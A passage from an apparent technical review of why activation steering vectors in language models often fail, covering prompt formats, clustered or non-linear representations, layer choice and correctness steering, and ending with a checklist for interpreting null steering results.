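Changing the prompts didn't help either. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven prompt formats. Each used one or more of three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors made with different formats from the same dataset had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format steered clearly better than the others. Depending on the format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of all questions. For many pairs of formats, steering effects correlated above 0.8 across datasets, so a behaviour that was hard to steer with one format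 was usually hard to steer with the others. Correlations across individual questions varied much more, and some were negative.

Comparing the formats also shows that higher agreement doesn't always mean better steering. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs were enough to reproduce the full vector almost exactly in most datasets, but these vectors steered no better. Every pair in a dataset contains the same two opposing instructions, which add the same difference each time and raise agreement whether or not that difference controls the behaviour. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but a researcher can't improve a vector just by finding prompts that raise agreement.

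### Non-linear representation or the wrong choice of place

Braun concludes that unreliable vectors fail because the behaviour has no single direction in the model. The shorter paper allows that the training examples may be at fault. Low agreement isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it can occur even when the property is perfectly linear. For example, if every activation difference is (1, 0) plus unrelated variation of length 2 in other directions, agreement is only about 0.45. All seven formats also used the same layer and drew on the same datasets.

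Clusters can produce low agreement too. Suppose two negative clusters lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and their positive counterparts lie at (0, 4) and (14, 0). A straight line separates the classes, so a linear probe can read the property. The first cluster needs a shift of (0, 4) and the second a shift of (4, 0), but the class-mean vector is (2, 2). Adding it moves each activation half the needed distance along one axis and equally far along the other, which doesn't help.

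Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) state in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that using a single vector assumes both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. In that case, adding the difference between their means turns one distribution into the other with the least total squared movement. If the classes have several clusters or different shapes, it generally doesn't. Their method groups each class into clusters, matches negative clusters to nearby positive ones, and computes a shift for each match. It then moves a new activation by a weighted average of these shifts, giving more weight to the closest clusters. In their tests, this reduced toxic text more than earlier methods. *IDEEA* (2026) also uses clusters to adapt the vector to the input. Better results from a more flexible method are consistent with clusters in the representation, but they don't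 prove that clusters caused the simpler method to fail.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives direct evidence that steering can fail because the vector is applied at the wrong layer. The study applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and measured how often the correct next token ranked first. In Gemma 2 2B, this rate was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of task and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Vectors meant to change the answer "London" to "Paris" had no effect at the middle layer, the usual choice, but worked at layer 22. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the highest rate at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

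Late layers have an advantage in this test, because Billa measures only the next token. With layer depth held constant, the correlation across the five kinds of task fell to 0.51. Billa also calls a concept non-linear when a small trained network can recover the answer but the output step can't. For sequences such as days of the week, the network was right 91% of the time at layer 5, long before the output step recovered any answers. But the information could be linear and lie along a direction that the output step doesn't use. A trained linear probe at the same layer would help separate these explanations.

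Other experiments also point to the choice of place:

- In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of adding probe weights at one layer disappeared within a few layers, but it reached the output when the researchers steered a range of layers.
- *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) replaced activations with those from another prompt. In base models this worked best at the layer where a probe read the grammatical information most accurately, but in instruction-tuned models it worked best ten layers later. Adding a vector had no effect.
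- *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) successfully steered the output language, but the best layer varied with the model, its size and the pair of languages.

Better choices don't make every property steerable, however. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve puzzles by combining six numbers to reach a target, going back when it hits a dead end. Early on, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. Because the model had only 3 million parameters, *ChainSearch* could extensively test probe, class-mean and directly optimised vectors across token positions, parts of the model and strengths. None consistently improved the solutions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a correctness direction with the same result, though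 its tests were small.

Directly optimised vectors also fail, so the method for choosing a direction is less likely to be the cause, and the failure can be explained without a curved representation. A vector for French can make the same change in every reply, but correcting an answer requires a different change for each question. One puzzle needs an addition where another needs a multiplication, and a vector for correctness contains neither solution. Liu's results also fit this explanation. Non-linear probes classified the errors no better than linear ones, so the signal doesn't seem to need a curved representation.

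The evidence doesn't support one explanation for all failures. For facts expressed in a single token, the better-tested explanation is that the intervention was at the wrong layer. Steering for correctness probably fails mainly because no constant change would be right for every input. Non-linear representation remains a plausible explanation for Braun's least steerable behaviours, but a search over layers should come first.

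### Checks for a null result

1. **Confirm that the intervention can work.** Steer a property known to respond, at the same layer and tokens and with the same relative strength. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), steering towards a different answer at the point where the model writes it changed none of 400 answers, so the paper draws no conclusion from its main test. Liu's refusal control did work, but at later layers and higher strengths than most of the medical tests.
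2. **Look at the interval and the individual answers.** A wide interval can hide a useful effect, and an average of zero can hide many corrections and as many new errors.
3. **Read the property again at later layers.** If the change fades, try a later layer or several layers at once.
4. **Test other tokens and both signs.** Include the last prompt token, and subtract the vector as well as adding it.
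5. **Replace the whole activation with one from a matching example.** If this changes the behaviour and the vector doesn't, the place is suitable and the fault lies with the direction, its strength or the use of a fixed shift. If neither works, try another place.
6. **Compute separate vectors for different kinds of input.** If each works on new inputs of its own kind but their average doesn't, the property probably needs more than one direction.
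7. **Ask whether the same change would be right for every prompt.** If it wouldn't, use the direction to flag doubtful answers instead.
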